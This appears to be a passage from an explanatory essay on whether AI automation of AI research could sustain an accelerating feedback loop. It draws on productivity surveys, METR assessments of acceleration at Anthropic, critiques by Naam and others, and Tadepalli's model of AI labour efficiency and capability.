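The loop could also weaken after a fast start. If two stages of training each use half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, making that stage ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold. Cutting its compute use to zero would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI could speed up progress on tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, without a similar gain in work that matters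 to the wider economy.

### Adding the money loop

In Cunningham and colleagues' wider model, revenue also pays for compute and data, so progress can accelerate even if the research loop doesn't exceed 1 by itself. If a laboratory invests a fixed share of its revenue in training compute, this reinvestment alone sustains an acceleration once an extra ECI point raises revenue by about 15%. The threshold is the same as before because compute and efficiency have the same effect on capability.

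The frontier advances by about 14 ECI points a year, so Todd's growth rates for combined revenue imply growth of about 11% per point in 2025 and 15% in early 2026, close to the threshold. But this calculation attributes all revenue growth to better models, when many customers are only starting to use abilities that existed earlier. Laboratories also can't buy compute at a constant price when chips are scarce. The true effect of an extra point is probably well below 15%.

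### Evidence on AI research labour

Workers' estimates of how much AI helps them have risen quickly. The first two rows of the table come from surveys cited by Cunningham and colleagues, and the last two from informal polls reported in The Indian Express.

| Group | Time or model | Reported productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers surveyed by METR | early 2026 | 1.4–2× |
| Anthropic's staff | Claude Mythos Preview | about 4× |
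| Anthropic's staff | Claude Mythos 5 | about 6× |
| Anthropic's staff | strongest internal model, October 2026 | about 12× |

According to Infobae, METR regards the latest polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and how the survey presented them. People are also poor judges of how AI affects their productivity. An influential METR experiment in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers less productive, at a time when many developers believed it helped them.

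The amount of code produced is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if research output has an elasticity of 0.4 with respect to code, eight times the code raises output 2.3-fold. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. AI models may write longer code than people do, or write code for less valuable projects.

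OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The growth suggests that OpenAI finds AI labour increasingly worth the compute, but without knowing the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether AI labour has become a major input.

The same disclosure could lower the estimated returns to research. Suppose coding inference accounts for 10% of research spending and grows 100-fold every six months for a year. Total research effort would then grow about 1.7 times as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Each unit of effort would produce less unless algorithmic progress sped up by the same factor.

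Anthropic also measures the share of its research that AI leads. A September 2026 post put it at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This measure doesn't account for the value of the work, so it could rise quickly if AI took over many routine projects. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress at that stage.

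METR's study two months later came closer to finding one, estimating the overall acceleration on well-specified tasks at about 2x, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. According to thezvi, Anthropic's system cards had put the acceleration at 1.5x or more in September and later at about 1.7x.

A 12-fold rise in staff productivity is compatible with a twofold rise in the pace of progress. If staff have a weight of one third in research effort, the productivity gain would raise effort only 2.3-fold. The effect on capability would be smaller still, because capability also depends on training compute. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that AI mostly assists people and rarely contributes on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

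Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organisations very uncertain. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

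Anthropic's official position has moved towards METR's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR says that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was accelerating progress. METR also thinks it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research in July. In its November filing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee.

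### Naam's critique and the replies

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden jump to superintelligence soon. The calibration above gives similar figures under cautious assumptions. If staff have a weight of one third, the loop is about five times too weak with a fourfold productivity gain and about 11 times too weak with a twofold gain.

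*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later essay on the same blog, summarises Naam's other arguments. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the one before. Faster progress would also take exponentially more compute and money. He saw no sign that progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think it has accelerated, but that each unit of progress costs more than before.

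METR's findings, which appeared after Naam made his claim about acceleration, are the strongest evidence against it. But the public ECI has kept rising at a fairly steady rate. The findings also don't refute his estimate of the loop's strength, because a loop well below the threshold can still double the pace of progress for a time.

Some sceptics think money explains more of the acceleration than AI labour does. *Iron Makes Iron* mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its capabilities. Since METR is confident that training compute wasn't the cause, the objection would have to be about experimental compute. Anthropic's total compute bill can't settle whether experimental compute was the cause, because it includes the cost of serving customers.

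Dwarkesh Patel replies to the sceptics by comparing AI research with mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. He thinks a system with enough persistence could similarly make many easy discoveries in AI research. His comparison suits tasks such as speeding up code, where a model can test thousands of ideas cheaply. It is weaker for new training methods, because checking one may take a large, expensive experiment.

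### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI labour

AI can contribute more to research by doing its present tasks more efficiently or by learning to do new ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the two separately. Treating all research labour as one quantity implies that enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field, which Tadepalli finds implausible. In his model, a laboratory must do many kinds of task, and a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

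Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, X the amount of AI labour that a laboratory's chips supply, and L the number of human researchers. X is measured in human equivalents. If the laboratory divides people and AI among the tasks as well as possible, research output is

R = (α^(1/σ) × X^s + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ measures how easily one kind of task can replace another, and Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61. The formula holds while α is at most X/(L + X). Beyond that point, AI can do more kinds of task than it has labour for, so people do some of them, and output is L + X. The table shows research output relative to what the same people would produce without AI.

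| AI labour relative to human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.3× | 11× | 11× |
| 100× | 5.5× | 68× | 101× |
| Unlimited | 5.9× | 370× | about 130,000× |

When AI can do only half the tasks, increasing its labour from 10 times to 100 times that of people hardly helps, because people remain the bottleneck in the other half. When AI can do 90% of the tasks but supplies only 10 times as much labour as people, raising that share to 99% adds almost nothing. A laboratory in that position needs cheaper AI labour or more chips.

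With human staff and physical chips fixed, a lasting acceleration requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli assumes that each 1% improvement in AI technology raises the labour per chip by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Using the exponents of the Jones equation, λ for research effort and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find, his conditions are

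λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The first means that doubling cumulative research effort must more than double the AI labour that the same chips supply. The second means that doubling that effort must also more than double the output the laboratory could reach with unlimited AI labour, which is L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), the bottom row of the table.

Tadepalli estimates the first quantity at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the second at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The second estimate comes from METR's time horizon and the distribution of task lengths. If, for example, the share of tasks longer than h falls as h^(−0.5), each doubling of the horizon reduces the share of tasks AI can't yet do by 29%. This assumes that the tasks AI can't do are the longer ones, but some short tasks may need judgement that the horizon doesn't measure.

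Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. A lasting acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

Cunningham and colleagues' product of 0.6 and Tadepalli's 49% are compatible because they describe different times. The 0.6 measures the loop while people still do much of the work, and the 49% concerns whether the loop would eventually sustain itself as AI took over more tasks. Both figures depend heavily on how much efficiency improves per unit of research effort, which is about 1 in both analyses.

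Tadepalli counts only the inference compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out experimental and training compute. His estimate of a 49% chance of a lasting acceleration with fixed hardware therefore doesn't allow for the possibility that AI researchers have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. If research labour and experimental compute are poor substitutes for each other, the chance is lower.

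The time each round takes also limits how fast such an acceleration could be. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, shows that capabilities can grow towards infinity by a fixed date only if that time rapidly approaches zero. If every round takes six months and doubles capability, growth is exponential. If each six-month round instead multiplies capability by more than the last, growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. To shorten the rounds, laboratories would have to speed up experiments and training runs as well as the research between them.
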